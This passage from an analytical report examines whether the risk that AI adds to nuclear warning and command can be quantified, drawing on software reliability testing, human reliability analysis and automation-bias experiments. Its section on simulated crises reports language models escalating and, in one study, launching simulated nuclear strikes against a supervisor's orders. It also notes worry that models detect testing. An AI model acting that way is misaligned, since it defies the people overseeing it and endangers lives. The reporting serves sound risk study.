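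The example follows one initiating event. Other AI failures, such as an invented intelligence report that starts a crisis, need their own trees. Hellman values the method partly because it can reveal paths to nuclear use that analysts would otherwise miss. Any such path that AI opens adds risk, and in case B an extra 2 in a million would cancel the benefit.

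## Can the failure rate of an AI component be measured?

Evaluators can measure the failure rate of an AI component if the rate is fairly high and the tests resemble the conditions of use. Testing alone cannot establish a very low rate or a rate for conditions that have never occurred, and both problems arise in nuclear command.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

To show with 95 percent confidence that a component fails less than once in 10 million uses, testers need about 30 million representative trials without a failure, according to the 3/n rule. If the component fails once during the test, they need about 47 million trials in total.

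How often a component with a failure rate of one error in 10 million uses would fail depends on what counts as a use. A detector that examines ten frames a second makes about 315 million decisions a year, so at that rate it would still produce about 30 false detections a year. Software that assessed only the events behind Missile Display Conferences would have had 255 uses in 1983, the busiest year in NORAD's public record. At that pace, it would make about one error every 39,000 years, but collecting 30 million real events to test the rate would take about 118,000 years.

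In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in systems such as flight controls. They took a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one test copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

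Butler and Finelli found one partial exception. If software receives inputs rarely and each trial takes a tenth of a second, testers can simulate years of operation in much less time. The expected test time for the same requirement falls to 32 years at one input per hour and 16 days at one input per month. They doubted that this would often help, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input and testers must also check every answer. Software that assesses a few hundred warning events a year may still qualify. Thirty million trials at a tenth of a second each would take only 35 days, so the obstacle is finding 30 million realistic events.

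Repairing errors as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed failure data from the testing of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further testing can build confidence that it has not.

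Littlewood and Strigini also derived a simple rule for an observer who starts with no evidence about a program. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has watched a component run for a thousand hours without a failure, and has no other strong evidence, can give only even odds that it will run for another thousand without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion such hours or have other strong evidence.

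### What can supplement testing

The developer's record is one source of such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier project as a trial of the development method. If ten projects in a row met their reliability target, a uniform prior still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will not. Adding a long test without failures strengthens the case, but they found that the combined evidence still falls far short of the most demanding requirements. The record also counts only if the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

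Another approach is to have several teams write different programs for the same task and use the output most of them agree on. Suppose each of three programs errs once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two will err together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can test the independence assumption at such low rates. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

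Experiments support the objection that separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every program, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. Using different designs does improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

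Formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no finite test can do. But Littlewood and Strigini write that a proof covers a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Nobody can specify exactly how every missile attack will look to a sensor, so a proof cannot show that a learned detector will recognize one. Engineers could still prove properties of the simpler software around the detector, such as that the system never issues a high-confidence alert unless both the satellite and the radar channel report an attack. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind.

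The most practical response is to require less reliability from each component. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear power industry under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Where a plant needed a lower failure rate, its designers had to provide separate protection. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many systems.

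The invented inputs for case A in the previous section require even less reliability from the AI itself. At 255 events a year, its 0.5 false tracks a year equal one error in 510 events, a rate that about 1,500 error-free trials would support. The AI and the cross-check fail together on one event in 10,200. Evaluators could support that figure by running about 30,600 trials of the two together with no joint failure, and they would not have to assume that the errors are independent. An assessment can therefore use failure rates that testing can support, provided that the trials resemble real events.

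Later authors have also rejected the idea that software reliability can never be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had not set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, the doubt is less about the number of trials than about the accuracy of the simulator and of the software that checks the results.

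### Why attack warning is especially hard to test

The simulator is the largest source of doubt in testing a component for attack warning. No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so developers must construct examples from missile tests, physics and assumptions about the enemy's plans. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that such an assumption is wrong and conservatively supposing that the system always fails if it is. If analysts see a 1 percent chance that the simulated attacks omit something essential, the estimated failure probability stays above 1 percent however many trials the component passes.

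A large test can also provide little evidence about the conditions that matter most. Suppose 1 percent of 30 million simulated events represent a crisis. If the component passes them all, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is one in 10 million, but the bound for crises is one in 100,000. That bound assumes that the developers know what sensor data will look like in a crisis.

Updates cause another problem because a test result applies only to the version of the model tested. Engineers who replace a part in conventional equipment can often retest that part and recalculate the reliability of the whole. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks do not divide easily into parts with their own failure rates, and that retraining or a new release can change how they make decisions. After an update, a strict evaluator would restart the trial count from zero. Evaluators could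 instead treat the old results as prior evidence, but would then have to justify assuming that the two versions behave alike.

Random tests reveal little about deliberate interference, because an adversary who finds the one input in 10 million that fools the component can use it every time. Specialists who try to fool the component can find such inputs, but their success rate depends on their skill and effort, so it cannot serve as the failure probability in an event tree.

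### What a warning is worth when attacks are rare

Even an accurately measured error rate is easy to misread. Suppose one assessed event in a million is a real attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. The probability that a warning is correct is

P(attack | warning) = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

where π is the share of events that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on harmless events. A million events produce on average 0.99 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so the detector is right about 1 percent of the time it warns.

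Catching every attack would barely change this result. Reducing false alarms to one in a million would make about half of the warnings correct. If a second, fully independent detector with the same error rates as the first had to confirm each warning instead, 99 percent would be correct. But if just 1 percent of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the figure falls to about half.

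Of the formula's three inputs, the false-alarm rate is the easiest to estimate, because evaluators can use data from harmless events. The public NORAD record alone contains 999 first-level alarms. To show that the detector catches at least 99 percent of attacks, evaluators would have to test it on about 300 simulated attacks without a miss. The third input, the share of events that are attacks, is unknown and may rise in a crisis along with the false-alarm rate.

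### Single answers and consistent answers

Language models are more likely to summarize intelligence or draft options than to read sensor data, and researchers have tested them much more openly than any military detector. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions formed 136 sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

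The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a set correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped less with visual perception than with text.

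If each answer had an independent 2 to 4 percent chance of being wrong, a model would give 16 correct answers in a row only 52 to 72 percent of the time. The five models did so more often because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Asking a model the same question again is a weak check because the model often repeats its mistake.

Kelly and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only questions that at least one of several models had failed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The results also do not show that people are more reliable, because individuals answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. The test is also small by the standards of safety engineering. Each model gave 3,264 answers, so even a perfect score would support only the claim that the error rate is below about one in 1,000.

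### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how language models make decisions in a crisis by having five of them act as leaders of invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five models escalated early in the simulations, sometimes suddenly. Most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, including launching simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

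Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

In Payne's study, three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred rarely, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline.

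In August 2026, a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists. It varied the wording and the country that the model advised, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models, and most of these were threats. The model most likely to choose nuclear use did so in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

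These percentages are not accident rates, because every escalation scenario starts in a crisis or conflict. To turn them into a yearly probability, an analyst would need to know how often crises occur, how often officials would consult such a model, and how often its advice would lead them to launch when they otherwise would not have. The five options in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios also leave out asking for better information, which a warning center does first.

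Payne's games included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Payne set the probability of these accidents in advance to see how the players would react, so their frequency is an input to the experiment.

The simulations provide better evidence about consistency. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. But a planning tool whose recommendation can change when the question is repeated or the options are reordered is a poor basis for a nuclear decision, whichever answer is best. Evaluators can measure this inconsistency without knowing how often crises happen.

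### Assessing risk without a reliable failure rate

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA to work without measured failure rates. Assessors begin with an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and also work backward from the harms to the features that enable them. They then record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate of likelihood and severity. Reviewers can dispute specific entries in this record, but the likelihoods still depend heavily on judgment.

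Jackson and colleagues report similar limits from a workshop with 22 specialists that focused on AI misuse and loss of control. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely it is to cause harm. Participants also worried that models may detect when they are being tested. There are no past catastrophes to check the risk estimates against. Jackson and colleagues see more promise in comparing several imperfect risk models, which may rank safeguards in the same order even when their estimates of total risk differ.

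Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory have tried to judge each prediction separately instead of relying on one failure rate for all conditions. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that compares each new input and the model's prediction for it with the closest training examples. If the match is poor, the control system discards the prediction and uses another method.

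They tested the filter on a neural network that estimates the peak fuel temperature in a reactor when a coolant pump slows down. All the data came from a simulation. On 255 incidents similar to the training data, the network was wrong by more than 10°C in about 80,000 of 510,000 predictions. The filter rejected all of these errors, along with 10.8 percent of the good predictions. On 255 incidents with lower temperatures, it again rejected every error, but it also rejected 46 percent of the good predictions.

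This result is weaker than it would be with half a million independent predictions, because each incident supplied 2,000 successive readings that closely resemble one another. If each incident counts as one trial, 255 incidents without an accepted error support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 85 incidents. When Shorthill and colleagues tuned the filter on the training data to discard fewer good predictions, some errors got through on new incidents. The network also had only two inputs, and the researchers leave models with many inputs to future work.

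A similar filter on attack-warning software could make it respond to an unfamiliar signal by reporting that it has no basis for an answer, instead of guessing confidently. But a real attack would also be unfamiliar, as would many odd events in a crisis. The software would then return the problem to its operators when they had the least time to solve it.

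## How often would people catch an AI error in time?

In the worked example, AI stops lowering the total risk once operators miss more than about 42 percent of its errors. Reactor analysts have methods for estimating such miss rates, and experimenters have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine. The experimental results range from under 10 percent to more than half, so they fall on both sides of the 42 percent threshold.

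### How reactor analysts estimate human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that people will fail at a task on which safety depends. The analyst breaks the task into steps, gives each step a starting error probability and adjusts it for the conditions. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how NRC analysts do this with a method called SPAR-H. The method separates diagnosis, meaning all the thinking from reading an instrument to deciding to act, from simple actions such as pressing a button. The reference page *SPAR-H* gives starting error probabilities of one in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for action.

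The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman describe the ratings as multipliers on the starting value. Most represent worse performance than usual, and a few represent better.

error probability = starting value × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

Checking whether an AI's missile track is real counts as diagnosis, which has a base error probability of 0.01. If the analyst multiplies this by 10 because time is barely adequate and by 5 because stress is extreme, the error probability becomes one in two. Whaley and colleagues describe extreme stress as a level at which most people's performance deteriorates drastically. They associate it with sudden events and with threats to a person's own safety, and an attack warning involves both. But they also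 warn against counting one difficulty twice. If the stress comes only from the shortage of time, the analyst should drop the second multiplier, which lowers the error probability to one in ten.

SPAR-H compares the time available with the time the task requires, including the time to gather information and consult colleagues. It gives credit for extra diagnosis time only when more than 30 minutes are available. An intercontinental attack allows 15 to 30 minutes of warning in total, so the credit never applies to an operator checking a missile track.

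The NRC's newer approach treats the time people need as a range. It distinguishes the probability Pₜ that they run out of time from the probability P꜀ that they reach the wrong conclusion anyway. If either is enough for failure and the two are independent, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − P꜀)

In Barrett and colleagues' model, operators run out of time to explain about 40 percent of apparent submarine attacks on the United States. If they also misjudge 10 percent of the cases they finish, their total failure rate is 46 percent. Training that cut their misjudgments to 1 percent would lower that rate only to 41 percent. For apparent land-based attacks, they run out of time on just 0.3 percent of alarms, so the same training would lower the total failure rate from about 10 percent to about 1 percent.

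Analysts must also account for the possibility that one error makes the next more likely. Under the NRC's guidance, they consider how failure of the first human action changes the context of later ones. For example, if a warning officer accepts a false track, the supervisor hears that a trained colleague has confirmed it and may look less critically at the same screen.

### Where the numbers come from

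*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra wrote for the NRC, collects the evidence behind such probabilities, including plant operating records, simulator exercises, experiments, data from other industries and expert judgment. They count about fifty human reliability analysis methods worldwide and write that many of the older ones lacked a strong basis in data. The resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable.

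The method's structure transfers to nuclear command better than its numbers do. The NRC's newer method divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. A warning center has to do all five: notice something odd about a track, work out that the track is false, decide to dismiss it, record the decision and convince the other centers. An analyst can use this list to find steps that a procedure leaves out.

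The reactor error rates come from crews who train in simulators for accidents that engineers understand fairly well. NORAD's operators also practiced on routine alarms, at 255 display conferences in 1983. But nobody has practiced on a real nuclear attack, and the leaders who join the final conference may never have handled a serious alarm. Using a reactor error rate for them means guessing that judging an attack warning is similar enough to handling a reactor accident.

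### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, such as accepting a false missile track, or errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants with the least AI background switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points. These figures include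 switches to correct answers, so they measure the AI's influence rather than the error rate. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Three years later, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where participants could verify the answer and the AI was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent range, 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but their denominators appear to include rounds in which the AI was right.

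Even 8.3 percent understates how many AI errors would go uncaught in a warning center, because it counts only changed answers. It leaves out cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft when the AI agreed with them. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds. If they did equally well in the test rounds, they started with the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time and switched to it another 8 percent of the time, so roughly 31 percent of the AI's errors went uncaught.

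The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators of a system that is almost always right may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the cadets did.

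*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real targeting aid. They found algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people distrust a machine more than they should. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the aversion was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on intelligence from human officers than from the AI, and that there was no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also compared willingness to approve a strike, not the share of AI errors that people catch.

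Aversion would make operators more skeptical of a false track, but it would also reduce the benefit of software that correctly explains an alarm. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

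People may behave differently in war than in an experiment. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, although it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the approvals reflected the confidence levels their commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the approvals resulted from a rule rather than a bias. An accident model needs to include such rules, because an order to accept the machine's output can keep even a skeptical operator from stopping an error.

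People seem to resist wrong advice best when they can see the evidence directly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot scenarios with and without software that labels objects on a screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple situations where participants trusted what they saw. This result does not carry over to warning centers, where staff cannot see the missile themselves.

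Two civilian studies from 2026 cover harder judgments. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people who reviewed court documents caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the accuracy they gained from its correct advice outweighed what they lost to its errors. The result was much worse in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which examined 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

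Agreement between AIs also makes their errors harder for people to catch. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Teams whose first answer was right were misled 1.7 percent of the time overall, but more than 10 percent of the time when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. If the models in a command system share errors, the automatic cross-check could therefore miss them, and operators could be less likely to object.

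| People | Wrong AI answers they adopted | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering teams | 1.7% | all cases in which the team was right at first |
| The same teams, when AIs agreed on a wrong answer | more than 10% | cases in which the team was right at first |
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Comparable civilians | 18.2% | rounds with wrong AI advice |
| People answering questions on which the AI was unsure | more than half | questions the AI got wrong |

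The experiments' results cannot be averaged because they use different denominators. The worked example's invented range of 0.1 to 0.7 for the share of errors missed is roughly as wide as the evidence warrants. The experiments cannot narrow it enough to show whether operators in a real warning center would miss closer to 10 percent of errors, as in case A, or 40 percent, as in case B.

### Expertise, explanations and displayed uncertainty

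Expertise helps somewhat, but the kind of expertise matters. The cadets did better than the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may be the reason, although their study design cannot prove it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and middling teams struck the best balance. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong software recommendations made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms.

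Explanations can make people trust an AI more without helping them spot its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams that received explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed the aversion to AI. That helps if the AI is usually right, but an operator facing a false track would be better off with the aversion.

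Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict looks more promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims when an AI was unsure. Displays that led people to over-rely on the AI helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and the evidence the AI had collected improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with and without this help differed by only 2.5 percentage points. A warning center could similarly show operators the sensor data and ask for their judgment before revealing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining human and AI judgments formed independently.

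The evidence on displayed uncertainty is thinner. Cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described their adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers had randomized whether the advice was correct, so the label was unrelated to its accuracy. Responding to confidence labels makes people safer only if the labels are accurate, and nobody can check the labels on attack warnings against real attacks.

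### Petrov as a sample of one

Keating suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" on nuclear decisions are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 missile alarm false. The case shows that a person can catch a serious machine error under pressure, but one success in one trial is weak evidence of how often people would do so. With a uniform prior, the mean probability that the next officer misses the error is one in three, and the 95 percent upper bound is 78 percent. Bringing that bound below 10 percent would take 28 such successes in a row.

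Even this calculation gives Petrov's case too much weight, because it treats the case as a random draw. The case is famous because he was right. An officer who passes on a false alarm that a colleague dismisses ten minutes later gets less attention, and a failure that ended in nuclear war might leave nobody to record it. NORAD's figures avoid this problem because they count every conference. Between 1977 and 1983, 999 events led to a Missile Display Conference, and operators settled all but six at that stage. These figures are good evidence about peacetime alarms from the sensors of the time, when the sensor sites had their own displays to consult.

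Petrov doubted the alarm because the system was new and showed only five missiles, but the next officer to face a false alarm may not have such clues. An AI system might run reliably for years before its first serious error. If its developers trained it on realistic simulated attacks, a false attack it reports might also look more plausible than five missiles.

### Why the AI and its operators need a joint estimate

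Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether analysts of nuclear plants can study an AI component by itself or must treat the people and the AI as one system. He expects existing methods of human reliability analysis to remain usable, since most modern ones start from the person's role rather than the technology. But the error probability they produce must describe people working with a particular AI, for at least three reasons.

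Operators can catch only the errors that leave some trace in what they see. If the AI's summary leaves out the contrary evidence for 30 percent of its errors, operators will miss at least those 30 percent, however well trained they are. This has the same effect on the event tree as the shared cause in case B. In the 2026 ship incident, the false report apparently looked like conventional intelligence, which may have given its readers little reason to doubt it.

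Signals that confuse the AI are often hard for people too, so an experiment that plants obvious errors at random will overestimate how often operators catch mistakes. The experiment needs to use errors that the system actually makes.

The last is practice. Suppose the AI reports a false track every two years, as in case A, and five crews share the watch equally. An operator who serves for three years has a 74 percent chance of never seeing one. Bye asks whether people who only monitor will keep the skills they need to intervene. A more accurate AI gives operators even less practice. If halving its errors doubled the share that operators miss, the AI would add as much risk as before.

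Bye suggests deliberately mixing good and bad AI advice to keep operators active, though he calls this a wild idea. In a warning center, the planted errors would have to stay in a separate simulator to avoid a repeat of 1979, when a training tape set off a false alarm.

Testing the team is difficult for a similar reason. If the AI errs once in 510 events, evaluators would need about 15,000 realistic events to observe operators facing 30 errors. Even if the operators caught all 30, evaluators could conclude only that they miss fewer than about one in ten. Evaluators can save time by making errors more common in the test, but then the operators learn to expect them. A compromise is to run the test at several error rates and see whether operators miss more errors as they become rarer.

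Human checking alone also cannot make up for a weak AI. Bye contrasts AI developers who are satisfied with 94 percent correct answers with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. To close that gap, operators could miss no more than one AI error in 60,000. SPAR-H's baseline error rate for human diagnosis is one in 100, before any allowance for stress.

### The leader's decision

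Human reliability analysis is little help in estimating the last branch of the tree, the probability that a leader who receives a convincing false warning orders a launch. The method averages over trained crews who perform similar tasks with a known correct outcome. In a launch decision, one person decides, and the choice depends on policy and temperament as well as on the warning. Applying the earlier SPAR-H example to a president would give a probability of one in two. This matches Barrett and colleagues' mean for a crisis only by coincidence, because their figure comes from a uniform prior with no data.

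The historical record contains almost no evidence of how often leaders would catch an error in time. Barrett and colleagues had only one case of a false alarm reaching the leadership as a possible attack, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They could not count the 1983 alarm because Petrov's judgment kept it from reaching the leadership as an attack. Even a longer record would cover only past leaders, and their successors might decide differently.

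Surveys and exercises can supply only indirect evidence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when its purpose was not lethal and when international bodies oversaw it. Such officers may one day advise a president, but the survey measured their attitudes, not whether they would catch a false warning. Shanahan considers wargames crucial but insufficient because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

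The president's choices also partly determine the launch probability, in a way that no property of the sensors or software does. If a president resolved never to launch until a nuclear detonation had confirmed the attack, and kept to that, the probability of launching on a false warning would be close to zero.

Analysts should therefore report the rate of unexplained false warnings that reach a leader before multiplying it by a guess at the probability that the leader launches. In case B, AI errors produce one such warning about every 200 years. Launch probabilities from 0.001 to 0.5 turn that rate into 5 to 2,400 launches per million years, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much of it comes from the guess about the leader.

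AI could change this launch probability too. Shanahan warns that a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, and wants anyone who uses generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning to disclose it. Disclosure would let a leader discount the AI's contribution or seek a second opinion, but it is unknown whether leaders would do so within minutes. An analyst should at least assign a separate launch probability to AI-supported warnings and show how the result changes if leaders find these warnings more convincing than others.

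## What do the models leave out?

The calculations so far assume that the list of accident chains is complete and that each probability is a fixed property of the system. Critics doubt both assumptions. They also question whether decades without nuclear war are good evidence of safety, and whether outsiders can check an assessment.

### Accidents that nobody listed

After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are impossible to foresee. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the meltdown to four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could have handled any one of them alone, but nobody had anticipated how the four would interact. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in certain systems, even if rare.

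Those systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators cannot easily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone has worked out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can reverse a bad decision, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow's chart places military early warning and nuclear plants among the systems with both features.

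Nobody can build a complete tree because there are too many possible interactions to examine, although nearly all of them are harmless. If American nuclear command comprises 250 systems, they form about 31,000 pairs and 159 million sets of four. Adding one AI component creates 250 new pairs and 2.6 million new sets of four.

Some dangerous combinations of events involve no broken equipment. In *A Perfect Record*, a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the United States went ahead with a scheduled test of an intercontinental missile in California, and an American spy plane strayed from Alaska into Soviet airspace. Either event could have looked like escalation, but a fault tree for the warning system would not include them.

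Adding safeguards can make matters worse. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident, as at Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the Fermi example but reject Perrow's pessimism. They agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but argue that designers can reduce both. Designers can also protect against causes they have not identified, just as ships carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed every way a ship could sink. Perrow also recommends in his entry that dangerous systems be redesigned to be simpler and more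 loosely coupled, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

Some safeguards in nuclear command work whatever the cause of a false alarm. A president who waits for a detonation before retaliating is protected even against false alarms from causes that no analyst has imagined. More time to decide gives weaker protection of the same kind. Causes missing from a model therefore undermine its estimate of total risk more than they undermine the case for such measures.

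Leaving out accident chains also biases comparisons between designs. Omitted chains cancel out only if both designs contain them. An AI component adds chains that the old system did not have, and the analyst will miss some of them, so the comparison will tend to favor the design with AI.

### Can a well-run organization compensate?

Researchers in a rival school, high reliability theory, argue that some organizations run hazardous technology with very few accidents because they train constantly, learn from mistakes and commit to safety at every level. Their evidence came from two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams.

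The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found that Perrow's fitted better. The abstract of his *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, failures spread quickly between tightly coupled systems, and members' parochial interests limit what an organization learns.

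In a 2007 incident that supports him, checks that were meant to back each other up failed together. Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Rowan reports that personnel at both bases broke procedure throughout, and that for 36 hours the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for.

There is also evidence that nuclear command organizations learn from accidents and false alarms. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air after a series of crashes in the 1960s, and NORAD improved its procedures after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But Dulac and colleagues point out that the organizations in the high-reliability studies had slack. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier can postpone flights in bad weather. A warning center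 cannot delay an incoming missile, so it resembles those organizations most in calm periods and least in a crisis.

Perrow also describes a dilemma that good management does not remove. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organization sees the whole system and there is no time to consult, but complexity calls for local judgment, because the people closest to the equipment are best placed to notice something odd. Petrov exercised local judgment in 1983. Software that merges all sources into one picture strengthens central control, while separate displays at the sensor sites preserve operators' ability to disagree with that picture.

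### Rivals who react

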